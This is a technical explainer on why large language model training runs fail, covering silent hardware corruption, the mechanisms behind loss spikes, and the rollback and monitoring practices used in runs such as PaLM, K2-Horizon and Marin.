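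These checks slow training by 0.86%, which adds about 19 hours to a 90-day run. At the rate in the table, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have about 11 incidents in that time, so the checks save time if they avoid more than about 100 minutes of delay per incident. The average NaN loss at ByteDance took less than that, but avoiding a single search lasting several days would more than make up for the 19 hours.

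### Removing the group before finding the fault

Training can resume before engineers know exactly what went wrong. In another incident at ByteDance, a run hung while the team was evaluating the model. The stack traces pointed to a pipeline of six machines, and ByteRobust replaced all six with spares and restarted the run. Engineers then tested the removed machines in the background and, after several days, found that two had defective GPU cores.

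Removing a typical group of eight machines takes six or seven healthy ones out of the run. Keeping all eight out for three days uses about 4,600 GPU-hours, as much as a 9,600-GPU job would waste by sitting idle for 29 minutes. Removing the group therefore wastes less GPU time than stopping the job to search, unless engineers can find the faulty machine very quickly.

The run also needs enough spares. ByteDance's rule provides four for 1,024 machines, so to replace a group of eight, the system would have to prepare another four from scratch. A design that lets training continue with one replica missing would avoid that wait.

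Removing a group also works only if the evidence points to a particular group. A NaN loss may not point to one, because the error has often spread to every replica by the time anyone notices. ByteRobust may then have to run all its other checks before the group replay, which probably explains much of the 71-minute average.

After removing machines from a run, operators have to decide which ones can return to service. If the standard diagnostic catches 70% of corruption cases, three in ten faulty machines will pass it and may corrupt another run.

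### Which errors damage the model

Many wrong numbers do no lasting harm. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied which ones do, using permanent faults that make the same GPU produce errors repeatedly. They simulated faults in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results. They then reproduced these patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models, with one faulty GPU out of 16.

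Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the number format, produced a model whose prediction quality was within 1% of normal. Faults had no measurable effect on quality when they occurred in 1% of steps or fewer, but they reduced it when they occurred in 5% or more. The damage was worse when the faults began early in training.

The location of the error also mattered. Errors in the gradients for a GPU's own weights did little harm, because the exchange averages them with the correct gradients from the other GPUs. Errors in the model's forward calculation, or in the gradients that one layer passes back to another, spread before any averaging and caused the most crashes, in about 60% of runs at comparable fault rates.

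The number format affected whether a fault caused a visible failure or a worse model:

| Format (smaller model) | Crashed | Finished with a changed model |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 41.9% | 0.5% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format based on the quality of the models that finished training, but FP8 runs also crashed most often. For a team on a schedule, a crash may still be better than a silent fault, because the team can restart at once instead of discovering weeks later that the model is worse than it should be.

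A common safeguard is to skip the update whenever the loss is NaN. In these experiments, this safeguard turned many crashes into brief loss spikes, but it couldn't catch errors that left the loss a valid number. Some models with a nearly normal loss still did worse on separate language tests.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with hardware errors that occur once and don't persist. Among errors in the forward calculation, the effects of those that raised the loss most at first tended to fade. The most lasting damage came from errors in the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, although these errors barely changed the loss at first. Computing those numbers twice, along with some checks that need less computation, protected small models and slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76%.

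All of these models were far smaller than Meta's 2-trillion-weight model. A larger run averages gradients over more GPUs, so a wrong gradient from one of them may do less harm. But averaging doesn't help if a GPU makes the error afterwards, while updating the weights it stores. LLM-PRISM didn't test this kind of error, which could explain why 32 neighbouring weights suddenly jumped in Meta's run.

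## What makes the loss spike

The loss can jump even when every chip works correctly. Google's PaLM model, with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) points out that the spikes did not recur when Google's engineers started from different checkpoints and trained on the same data. The data alone therefore can't have caused the spikes, and the state of the run must have contributed. Several proposed explanations start from what happens when a training step changes the weights too much.

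### Overshooting the valley

Picture the loss as a valley, with q as the distance from the bottom in one direction and λq²/2 as the loss. The curvature λ measures how quickly the walls get steeper. The slope at q is λq, so gradient descent with learning rate η moves to

q_new = q − ηλq = (1 − ηλ) · q

If ηλ, the learning rate times the curvature, is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. If it is 1.5, each step overshoots and lands on the other side of the minimum, half as far away. If it exceeds 2, every step lands further away than it started. At 2.2, the distance grows by 20% per step, and the loss, which is proportional to the square of the distance, is 38 times as high after ten steps.

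In a valley with constant curvature, this growth would never stop. For the loss to spike and then recover, ηλ has to fall back below 2. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates one way this can happen, using a model with two weights and the loss (w1·w2 − 1)²/2. Any two weights whose product is 1 give a loss of zero, so the minima form a long, curved valley. The curvature across the valley floor is w1² + w2², which has its minimum of 2 where both weights equal 1. With a learning rate of 0.95, training is stable where the curvature is below 2/0.95, or about 2.11.

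Suppose that training starts at w1 = 1.6 and w2 = 0.4. The product is 0.64, which is 0.36 too low. Gradient descent raises w1 by 0.95 × 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.137 and w2 by 0.95 × 0.36 × 1.6 = 0.547. The new product is 1.645, further from 1 than before:

| Step | w1 | w2 | w1·w2 | Loss | w1² + w2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.600 | 0.400 | 0.640 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.737 | 0.947 | 1.645 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
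| 2 | 1.156 | −0.117 | −0.136 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.030 | 1.130 | 1.164 | 0.013 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.970 | 0.828 | 0.015 | 1.67 |

The loss rises tenfold in two steps and then falls below its starting value. In the paper, training from almost the same starting point settled where the curvature was 2.01, just below the threshold. The overshooting had moved the weights from a part of the valley that was too steep for this learning rate to a gentler part.

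Crossing the threshold doesn't always cause a spike. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* also describes 144 successful training runs of a tiny transformer that ended with ηλ for the steepest direction between 2.0 and 2.4, yet the loss only jittered as it continued to fall. Researchers call this state the edge of stability. The curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches the threshold, and then the jitter lowers the curvature again. For a large spike, ηλ must exceed the threshold for longer or by more.

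### How Adam crosses the threshold

Adam can cause such a violation even if the curvature never changes. For each weight, let m be Adam's running average of the gradients, v its running average of their squares, and g the current gradient. Each step applies

v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

weight ← weight − η·m / (√v + ε)

The setting β2 controls how long v remembers old gradients, and ε is a tiny number, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the effective learning rate η/√v. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, derive the condition for stability in a valley of curvature λ:

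λ · η/√v < 2 · (1 + β1)/(1 − β1)

β1 controls how much weight the average m gives to past gradients. At the usual value of 0.9, the limit is 38, much higher than 2, because gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel in the average.

When training goes well, gradients shrink, and so does v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. This raises the effective learning rate, η/√v, until it crosses the stability limit. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this with a single weight θ and the loss θ²/2, which has a curvature of 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent is stable on this loss at any learning rate below 2. With Adam, the loss spiked at learning rates η far below 2, each time when η/√v reached about 38.

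Growing gradients should raise v and shorten the steps again, but v reacts slowly. In a test with β2 = 0.99, training crossed the limit at step 782 and the gradients began to grow. They were still so small compared with the older ones that v kept falling until step 845. At its rate of decay, those 63 steps are enough to raise the effective learning rate by another 37%. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, v kept pace with the gradients and the loss only oscillated.

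β2 strongly affects how quickly v responds to a large gradient. To double v in one step, a gradient must be about 32 times √v if β2 is 0.999, but only 4.6 times √v if β2 is 0.95.

#### Tests on language models

In a model with many weights, the loss can keep falling for a while after the steepest direction becomes unstable. In one small network, Adam crossed the stability limit at step 179, but the loss began to spike only at step 184, when the gradient had turned toward the steep direction. Bai and colleagues therefore measured the curvature along the gradient as well as the maximum curvature.

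In a test of this measure, a transformer with 10 million weights had seven loss spikes. Before each one, v in some layers fell by almost exactly 0.1% per step, the rate at which it decays when new gradients contribute nothing (β2 was 0.999). The curvature along the gradient stayed above the limit for three steps in a row at all seven spikes and at no other time. Retraining with β2 lowered to 0.9 reduced the spikes.

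The largest test used a model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. The loss spiked several times with β2 = 0.999, and lower values of β2 consistently made spikes rarer. Bai and colleagues examined one spike closely, between steps 14,250 and 14,400. The gradients in some layers shrank before the spike, and the curvature along the gradient then crossed the limit, as the theory predicts.

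These experiments are good evidence that a v that updates too slowly can cause spikes, but they are weaker evidence about the largest runs, because many teams already use a β2 of 0.95 or lower and still get spikes. Measuring curvature in models much larger than 200 million weights also takes a lot of computation, so direct checks of the mechanism have been limited to models much smaller than frontier models.

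Engineers can also push a run over the limit by changing its settings. In *COPUS* (2026), a study of changing the batch size during training, spikes were most visible just after the batch size and learning rate went up together, and the loss recovered from all of them within a few steps. The higher learning rate is probably the main cause. The paper attributes the spikes to v still reflecting the old gradients, but larger batches usually give smaller, less noisy gradients, so an outdated v should be too large and make the steps shorter. *Musec* (2026), a paper on a different optimizer, Muon, shows a similar spike near step 400 with every method it tested, exactly when the schedule raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and let the model attend to more text at once.

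### Meta's earlier theory

Researchers at Meta had suspected since 2023 that the Adam optimizer causes loss spikes. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) compared four models, all trained with β2 = 0.95. The model with 546 billion weights had prominent spikes, the one with 65 billion had moderate instabilities, and those with 7 and 30 billion had none.

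In their theory, the problem starts in the early layers, which learn useful features and then receive very small gradients. In the largest model, the gradients of four layers had norms well below ε. Dividing by √v normally compensates for small gradients, but if √v is much smaller than ε, the update is close to zero. A steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ gives about 1% of a full-sized update, and one of 10⁻⁷ gives about 91%.

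The early layers therefore stop changing while later layers keep learning. Because the batches are also very large, the early layers get nearly the same gradient at every step. Eventually a rare batch requires different early features, and the gradient in those layers rises above ε. Many weights that had barely moved then receive large updates at once. These updates point in a poor direction and set off a chain reaction of even larger gradients. In the 546-billion-weight run, gradients in the early layers jumped one step before the loss did. Training usually recovered within about a dozen steps, once the gradients varied enough again, but the theory doesn't explain why the loss sometimes stayed high.

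The Meta theory and the account from Bai and colleagues both start with shrinking gradients in a few layers. The Meta theory requires an unusual batch to start the spike, but the single-weight example from Bai and colleagues has no batches. In a large run, a falling v may cause the instability and an unusual batch may then determine when the loss spikes.

### Noise that doesn't average out

Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, propose that random sampling of the data can cause spikes by itself. They noticed that the ordinary ups and downs of the loss follow the order of the data, so these look alike in two runs with the same order. However, two transformers that differed only in their random starting weights spiked at different steps.

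The paper then studies a much simpler model with constant curvature, trained on batches of eight examples. Normally, random effects in thousands of directions average out and the loss follows a smooth curve, but they don't average out when a few directions dominate the data. The strongest direction accounted for about 53% of the variation in the inputs in the setting that produced spikes, and less than 1% in the setting that didn't. Spikes also required a learning rate close to the point where training diverges.

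Plain gradient descent on random batches has no v, yet the simple model spiked when trained with it, so Adam's slow average can't be the only cause of loss spikes. β2 still matters in this account. Tian and Paquette produced spikes in a transformer by setting β2 close to 1, and a simulation based on one of the transformer's checkpoints predicted the unstable behaviour. They also derived a schedule for β2 that improved training.

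### Gradients that grow from layer to layer

The gradient travels backward through every layer of the model, and each layer can enlarge it. Over 80 layers, growth of 1% per layer roughly doubles the gradient, while growth of 10% per layer multiplies it by about 2,000. In *Spike No More* (2023), Takase, Kiyono and colleagues traced part of this growth to how engineers set the model's starting weights.

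Each part of a transformer layer adds its result to a copy of its input, called the shortcut. For the part known as the feed-forward network, Takase and colleagues found that the enlargement is at most

1 + C · σ1σ2/σx

where σ1 and σ2 are the typical sizes of the two sets of weights, σx is the typical size of the numbers in the shortcut, and C depends on the width of the model. Attention, the other part, has a similar limit. A small σx therefore permits large gradients.

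In the first layers, σx is close to the size of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. A common method for setting starting weights makes embeddings smaller as the model gets wider, which gives a reason for larger models to be less stable. The typical size is about 0.01 at a width of 4,096, and would be about 0.004 at the 20,480 width of Meta's 546-billion-weight model.

Takase and colleagues tested models with 350 million and 1.7 billion weights. The standard versions had spikes, more often at the larger size, while the versions with embeddings of a typical size near 1 had none. With 13 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began to rise at about step 10,000 and kept rising until training could not continue, while the model with larger embeddings trained normally. At a learning rate of 0.0001, both versions trained without trouble and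 performed about equally well, so the starting weights mattered only at the higher learning rate.

Takase and colleagues assume that sudden growth in the gradient norm causes loss spikes, but that doesn't make the norm a useful predictor of them. According to *K2-Horizon*, the norm gave little warning of spikes, and Molybog and colleagues saw jumps in the gradient that were not followed by a spike.

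### Growing attention scores

Attention lets each token draw on information from others. The model computes a query for one token and a key for another, and multiplies them to get a score. Softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If there are only two scores and they differ by 1, the shares are 27% and 73%. If they differ by 10, the larger one gets 99.995%, so nearly all the information comes from one token.

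If the queries and keys both double in size, the attention scores quadruple. Google researchers first described growth in these scores as a problem in a vision model with 22 billion weights. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced it in much smaller models by raising the learning rate (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023). Larger models diverged at lower learning rates when nothing limited the size of the queries and keys. When the team kept queries and keys at a fixed scale, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, about 2,000 times the rate used for K2-Horizon.

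Wortsman and colleagues, though, studied slow divergence and explicitly excluded loss spikes. In *DriveZero* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, limiting a vision model's attention scores removed its loss spikes. In Musec, limiting attention scores helped in small language models trained with the Muon optimizer, but the loss still oscillated.

High attention scores don't necessarily ruin a training run. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model with 7 billion weights. Each attention head in a model computes its own set of scores, and more than two dozen heads in this one exceeded 100, the threshold at which some teams intervene.

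The damage may depend partly on the precision of the arithmetic. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compares emergency fixes for attention that collapses in low-precision training. Limiting the queries and keys restored normal training in both runs tested, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Adjusting the softmax at the same step failed, leaving losses of 6.45 and 8.07. Capping the scores also worked, but only when the cap weakened the gradients reaching the queries and keys. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related problem in FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention. FlashAttention's rounding errors were biased in one direction instead of cancelling out, which corrupted the weight updates.

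### Rounding errors and time bombs

Chen and colleagues studied how rounding affects the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score that softmax turns into a probability. They trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights, holding queries and keys at a fixed scale to rule out growing attention scores. They distinguish between fast spikes, which training can recover from, and "time-bomb" spikes, in which a run looks healthy for a long time and then diverges for good.

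#### The trigger and the weakness behind it

A few tokens account for most of the height of a fast spike. In a model with 162 million weights, the worst prediction came after text ending in "Command". The next token was "ery", completing the word "Commandery", but the model put almost all its probability on the unrelated token "ible". The loss on that token was 610, whereas guessing at random among the 50,260 tokens would give about 10.8. When Chen and colleagues replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7.

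Chen and colleagues conclude that the data batch is just the trigger for a loss spike, and that the underlying weakness is in the weights and the optimizer's averages. Skipping the batches that set off spikes and restoring an earlier optimizer state postponed the next spike but didn't prevent it. A run that differed only in its random seed had no such spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well.

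A small change to the architecture mattered far more. Many models rescale the numbers that pass between layers and then multiply them by adjustable weights called gains. The models with fast spikes had no gains, and adding them eliminated the spikes in all five pairs of runs that Chen and colleagues compared.

#### Slow drift in the output scores

Models with gains can still diverge late in training. Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the loss of the run with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered.

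The problem builds up because Adam scales the updates for common and rare tokens differently. For each prediction, the gradients push the score of the correct token up and the others down by amounts that sum to zero, so the average score should stay constant. But Adam divides each gradient by its own √v, which is larger for common tokens than for rare ones. The adjusted updates no longer sum to zero, so the average drifts a little with every step.

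The drift is harmful only because computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Most large runs do much of the calculation in the 16-bit BF16 format, where neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048.

If a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 0 and 1, their probabilities are 27% and 73%. If both scores drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 rounds both to −1,024, which erases the difference between them and makes the probabilities 50% and 50%.

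To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues changed only the precision of the output layer. They trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens and counted how many of the five runs in each setting ended in a time bomb:

| Precision of the output layer | Learning rate 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0 of 5 |
| BF16 calculation, 32-bit stored weights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
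| BF16 for both | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The scores grew in the 32-bit runs too, but those runs remained stable. This is the most convincing result in the paper because it shows that the scores can grow without destabilizing training. In the BF16 runs, rounding errors grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Three quite different methods of controlling the scores kept the rounding errors small and prevented the time bombs. One replaced Adam with a simpler optimizer in the output layer only.

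Correcting how the loss is calculated from the scores helped less. With BF16 for both stored weights and arithmetic, the correction delayed the failures, but all five runs still diverged. Rounding has already erased differences between the scores before the loss is calculated, and a better loss calculation can't restore them.

A faulty chip makes errors that a healthy one would not. Here every chip rounds correctly, so replacing hardware would achieve nothing.

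### Which explanations fit together

The sizes of the models differ enormously from study to study:

| Source | Proposed cause | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | v falls and then reacts too slowly | One weight to 187 million weights |
| Molybog and colleagues | Early layers stop changing, then move all at once | 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion weights |
| Tian and Paquette | Sampling noise in a few dominant directions | Simple constant-curvature models and a transformer |
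| Takase and colleagues | Small embeddings let gradients grow | 350 million, 1.7 billion and 13 billion weights |
| Wortsman and colleagues | Attention or output scores grow (slow divergence) | 2.4 million to at least 1.2 billion weights |
| Chen and colleagues | Output scores drift and rounding errors grow | 28 million to 1.4 billion weights |

Most of these causes can occur in the same run. Growing attention scores or badly scaled embeddings could make the loss more sensitive to each step, while a falling v makes the steps longer. Either change brings the run closer to the stability limit, so a run affected by both would reach it with a smaller change in each.

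Researchers disagree about whether the curvature has to change for the loss to spike. An older explanation is that spikes happen because the valley gets steeper as the loss falls. Experiments by Bai and colleagues, and by Tian and Paquette, show that spikes can occur without this steepening. They don't rule out that changes in curvature matter in large models, where Bai and colleagues expect curvature and Adam's averages to interact.

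Higher precision prevented divergence in the 32-bit runs, as the rounding explanation predicts. It shouldn't have helped if drifting output scores were harmful in themselves. But this result covers only late divergence in small models. As of November 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* still listed the cause of spikes in large runs as an open question.

### Why small experiments can mislead

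Small models seldom spike at ordinary learning rates, so researchers raise the rate until they do. Chen and colleagues used rates around 0.1, about 700 times the rate for K2-Horizon. They acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to spikes that arise naturally in larger models. Meta's results point the same way. Its 546-billion-weight model spiked at about 0.00002, while the 7-billion-weight model remained stable at five times that rate. (Meta also used batches 32 times as large for the bigger model, so size may not be the only reason.)

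Short tests can miss problems that take time to build up. When Chen and colleagues trained their 28-million-weight models on 4 billion tokens, training ended before any serious trouble appeared, but the same settings led to serious trouble on 16 billion. Large runs can also spike late. In K2-Horizon's 32-billion-weight model, 48% of spikes came after the first 40% of training.

Experimental settings can also create or hide a particular kind of spike. The fast spikes disappeared when Chen and colleagues added gains, which many current models already have. For the time-bomb tests, they turned off weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, because weight decay delays the failure. A large run with weight decay might finish before its output scores drift far enough to cause the failure, or it might run long enough for the failure to happen anyway.

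Small experiments work better when researchers already know what to measure. Wortsman and colleagues tracked attention scores across several model sizes, extrapolated the trend, and correctly predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. A team can use that method to anticipate a known kind of divergence before committing thousands of chips. The team still can't use it to predict which step a spike will occur at, since changing only the random seed can move or prevent the spike.

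## Rolling back after a spike, and preventing the next one

Most loss spikes need no response. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes a biology model that had several brief spikes while training on 304 billion tokens. The developers did not intervene, and each time the loss returned to its earlier course within a few steps. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had about the same loss on held-out data, so the spikes did no hidden damage that this test could detect.

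*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an account of training the Ling language models, reports that a loss spike lasting many steps can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. When the Ling team detects a spike, it skips that update and mixes the data into later batches at random, which wastes a step but no data.

Skipping an update doesn't help once earlier updates have damaged the weights. The team then has to roll back, and it usually changes something to avoid repeating the spike. When Google trained PaLM in 2022, engineers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each of the roughly 20 spikes and skipped the batch that had set it off, according to *COPUS*. That adds up to about 2,000 repeated steps, plus the steps that ran between the start of each spike and the rollback.

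Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting OPT-175B. A lower rate makes each update smaller and less likely to overshoot, but the model may also learn more slowly. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, from a project that trains language models in public, concludes that a high learning rate is important.

Google also tested whether the data had caused PaLM's spikes. Its paper on PaLM reports that the spikes did not recur when engineers trained on the same batches from different checkpoints. Since skipping the batches had also worked, this suggests that the spikes depended on both the data and the state of the model.

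Sometimes the training data does cause a spike. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of the language model's training to passages with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated from beginning to end. A rollback would not have fixed the problem without also removing those passages.

### Measuring spikes in K2-Horizon

A much more detailed record comes from *K2-Horizon*. To compare spikes across models, the K2 Team measured how far each loss lay above its recent level, relative to the usual fluctuations:

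z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median covers the most recent 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those losses from their median. Medians work better than averages because a few extreme losses barely move them. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve.

A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. If z followed a bell curve, it would exceed 5 by chance about once in 3.5 million steps. In one brief spike, the loss reached 1.07 against a median of 0.89, which gave a z of about 15. One unit of z was about 0.012, so a loss of 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

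*EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on optimizers, uses a similar measure and warns that it can miss a loss that stays high, because the median eventually rises too. The K2 Team avoided part of this problem by calculating the medians without the steps it later discarded.

#### The monitor

During training, the K2 Team used a simpler monitor with fixed thresholds. Every 30 minutes, it checked the losses from the previous 35 minutes. If ten losses in a row exceeded 0.97 and at least one of them exceeded 1.2, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. A more sensitive test, with five losses above 0.95 and one above 0.99, only alerted the engineers.

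The ten-step rule filters out most spikes. Half of the largest model's phase-1 spikes in the final training history lasted four steps or fewer. But a serious spike could continue for up to half an hour before the monitor detected it.

Fixed thresholds also need adjusting whenever the normal loss changes. When the largest model moved to new data in phase 2, its average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 and was still 0.98 at the end of the phase. Ordinary losses would therefore have met the first condition, with its threshold of 0.97, for most of phase 2, and only the 1.2 threshold would have separated a spike from normal training.

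### Forty rollbacks

After a spike, the K2 Team usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. It rolled the largest model back further 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The longest rollback undid 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training and 2% of phase 1.

One of the more serious spikes began at step 84,114. The loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still elevated when that attempt ended at step 84,547. The run then resumed from step 82,001, which discarded about 2,500 steps, and went through the same steps again without a spike.

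The same measure gives these totals for all six models:

| Model | Steps | Spikes in final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
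| 36B | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

In phase 1 of the largest model, 69% of the spikes were on branches that the team discarded, compared with 35% in phase 2. These shares are a weaker guide to how often the model became unstable than they seem, because a spike is counted again each time the run repeats it. In phase 1, the run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times. If each attempt ended in a spike, those attempts produced more than a fifth of the 184 spikes.

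The K2 Team doesn't give a total for the discarded steps or the hours they took, but the published figures set limits. Every rollback rewound more than 250 steps, and the deepest one in each phase is known, so the 40 rollbacks discarded at least 17,500 steps, or 3.9% of the 450,000 in the final history. The upper limit is about 164,000 steps, or 36%, which assumes that every rollback was as deep as the deepest in its phase. Neither figure includes steps lost in restarts from the latest checkpoint. The team has released its training logs, which should allow an exact count.

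#### Size is only part of the explanation

The largest model needed by far the most rollbacks per step, but the 7B model needed three times as many as the 32B. The 7B and 32B models were trained on the same data in the same order, yet the 7B had almost five times as many spikes. Its learning rate was twice as high, which may be one reason.

The 3.7B and 36B models also used the same data and learning rate, but the 3.7B model had about seven times as many spikes. The 36B model uses only about 4.7 billion of its weights for each token, so the two do similar amounts of computation. Nearly all of the 3.7B model's spikes passed without a rollback.

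The 0.9B model had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training, compared with 43 to 67% for the other models. It was the only model whose learning rate fell during pre-training, and the K2 Team suspects that the decline suppressed later spikes.

The largest model's later training on longer texts, mostly at lower learning rates, partly supports this. The final history of its 57,000 steps contains only 12 spikes, most of them barely above the threshold. The run was rolled back three times, about the same rate per step as in phase 2, but the deepest rollback discarded only 1,249 steps.

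The K2 Team credits some of the smaller models' stability to a change in how the model rescales the numbers passing between its layers. Ordinary rescaling fixes their overall size but still lets a single number reach about 72 in a layer 5,120 numbers wide. Splitting the numbers into four groups and rescaling each group separately halves that limit to about 36. The largest model didn't use this method and was the least stable. However, the 7B model used four groups and still had 43 rollbacks, while the 0.9B model didn't use the method and had only three, so we can't tell from the table alone how much it helped.

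### Stuck near step 199,500

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between there and step 199,542.

A rollback to step 196,000 finally got the run past this point. The run saved a new checkpoint at step 199,500 on the way, and four later attempts from that checkpoint also passed without a spike. If the old and new checkpoints had been equally likely to lead to a spike, the chance of a result this lopsided would have been about 1%.

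More spikes followed near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and the run got stuck again near step 200,520. It resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past that point only after another rollback, to step 200,000.

According to *K2-Horizon*, the monitor can resume from the same checkpoint any number of times. The K2 Team deliberately set no limit so that an engineer can identify the problem checkpoint from repeated failures at one step, then decide how far to go back.

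The run loses time until somebody steps in. If somebody checked every half hour and resumed the run once per check, forty attempts would take about 20 hours. The real figure may be lower, since one attempt that the team plotted in detail stopped within about six steps of the start of the spike. That is too soon for the ten-step rule, so something else may have stopped the run.

#### What the replays say about data and weights

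Google's test and the K2 Team's replays tried different combinations of data and checkpoint:

| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | K2-Horizon: spiked in five of the six attempts that got far enough | PaLM: recovered after skipping the batch |
| Different checkpoint | PaLM and K2-Horizon: no spike | – |

The two runs suggest that a spike needs both a vulnerable state and a particular stretch of data. PaLM's spikes disappeared when either one changed. In K2-Horizon, the spike usually returned when both stayed the same, assuming the replays used the same data in the same order. The spike's starting point varied by a few steps, which is evidence against a single bad batch as the cause.

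The K2-Horizon replays also fit another explanation, that the weights at step 199,500 were about to become unstable regardless of what data came next. Resuming from the old checkpoint with different data would have tested this, but the K2 Team doesn't report trying it.

Either way, a rollback may leave most of the weakness in place. LLM360's first K2 model, a predecessor of K2-Horizon, had a spike that began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. Its developers went back to checkpoint 160 and training returned to normal, but a second spike began at checkpoint 186, within the range they had repeated (LLM360). Skipping batches also only delayed the spikes in Chen and colleagues' small models.

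### Ten steps' warning

A reliable warning would let a team act before the loss jumps. The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm could provide one, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. The norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when each standard deviation above its usual level (on a logarithmic scale) went with 1.9 times the odds of a spike in phase 1 and 1.8 times in phase 2. It gave no measurable warning between 11 and 100 steps before a spike.

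The K2 Team points out that even the ten-step signal may be part of the spike. A monitor that checks the loss every half hour couldn't use the signal, so the training program would have to respond automatically.

Marin tried this kind of automatic reaction on a model with 32 billion weights. Its engineers noticed that large gradients often came before a spike, and that unusually large weight updates came before those gradients. At about step 56,400, they lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2, roughly the norm's usual level. At about step 72,200, they began to limit any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. A further rule skipped such updates. Marin concluded that these measures made the spikes milder but never got rid of them.

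### Controlling the attention scores

At about step 80,000 of the Marin run, the loss spiked and then settled at a higher level than before. The engineers first rebuilt the optimizer's averages from the last good checkpoint, which kept the run stable for a few thousand steps until the spikes returned. They then replaced Adam with Muon, but the loss eventually began to climb.

Marin's engineers stopped the spikes by adding QK-norm, which keeps queries and keys at a fixed scale, to the partly trained model. They kept most of what the model had learned and warmed up the learning rate again. The model then trained for another 80,000 steps before the next planned stage.

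The new warm-up may have helped too, but the earlier attempts had failed within a few thousand steps, so QK-norm probably helped most.

Adding QK-norm temporarily raised the loss. It recovered after about 10 billion tokens according to Marin's retrospective, or about 6.5 billion according to the team's working notes. That is 200 to 300 steps, less than 0.4% of the 80,000 that followed. Afterwards the loss was slightly lower than before the change. Marin doesn't report how much QK-norm slows each step.

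The Marin team had known about QK-norm from the start but left it out because its 8B model and a trial with a 70B model had been stable without it. Meta trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, so the team thinks the right settings might make it unnecessary.

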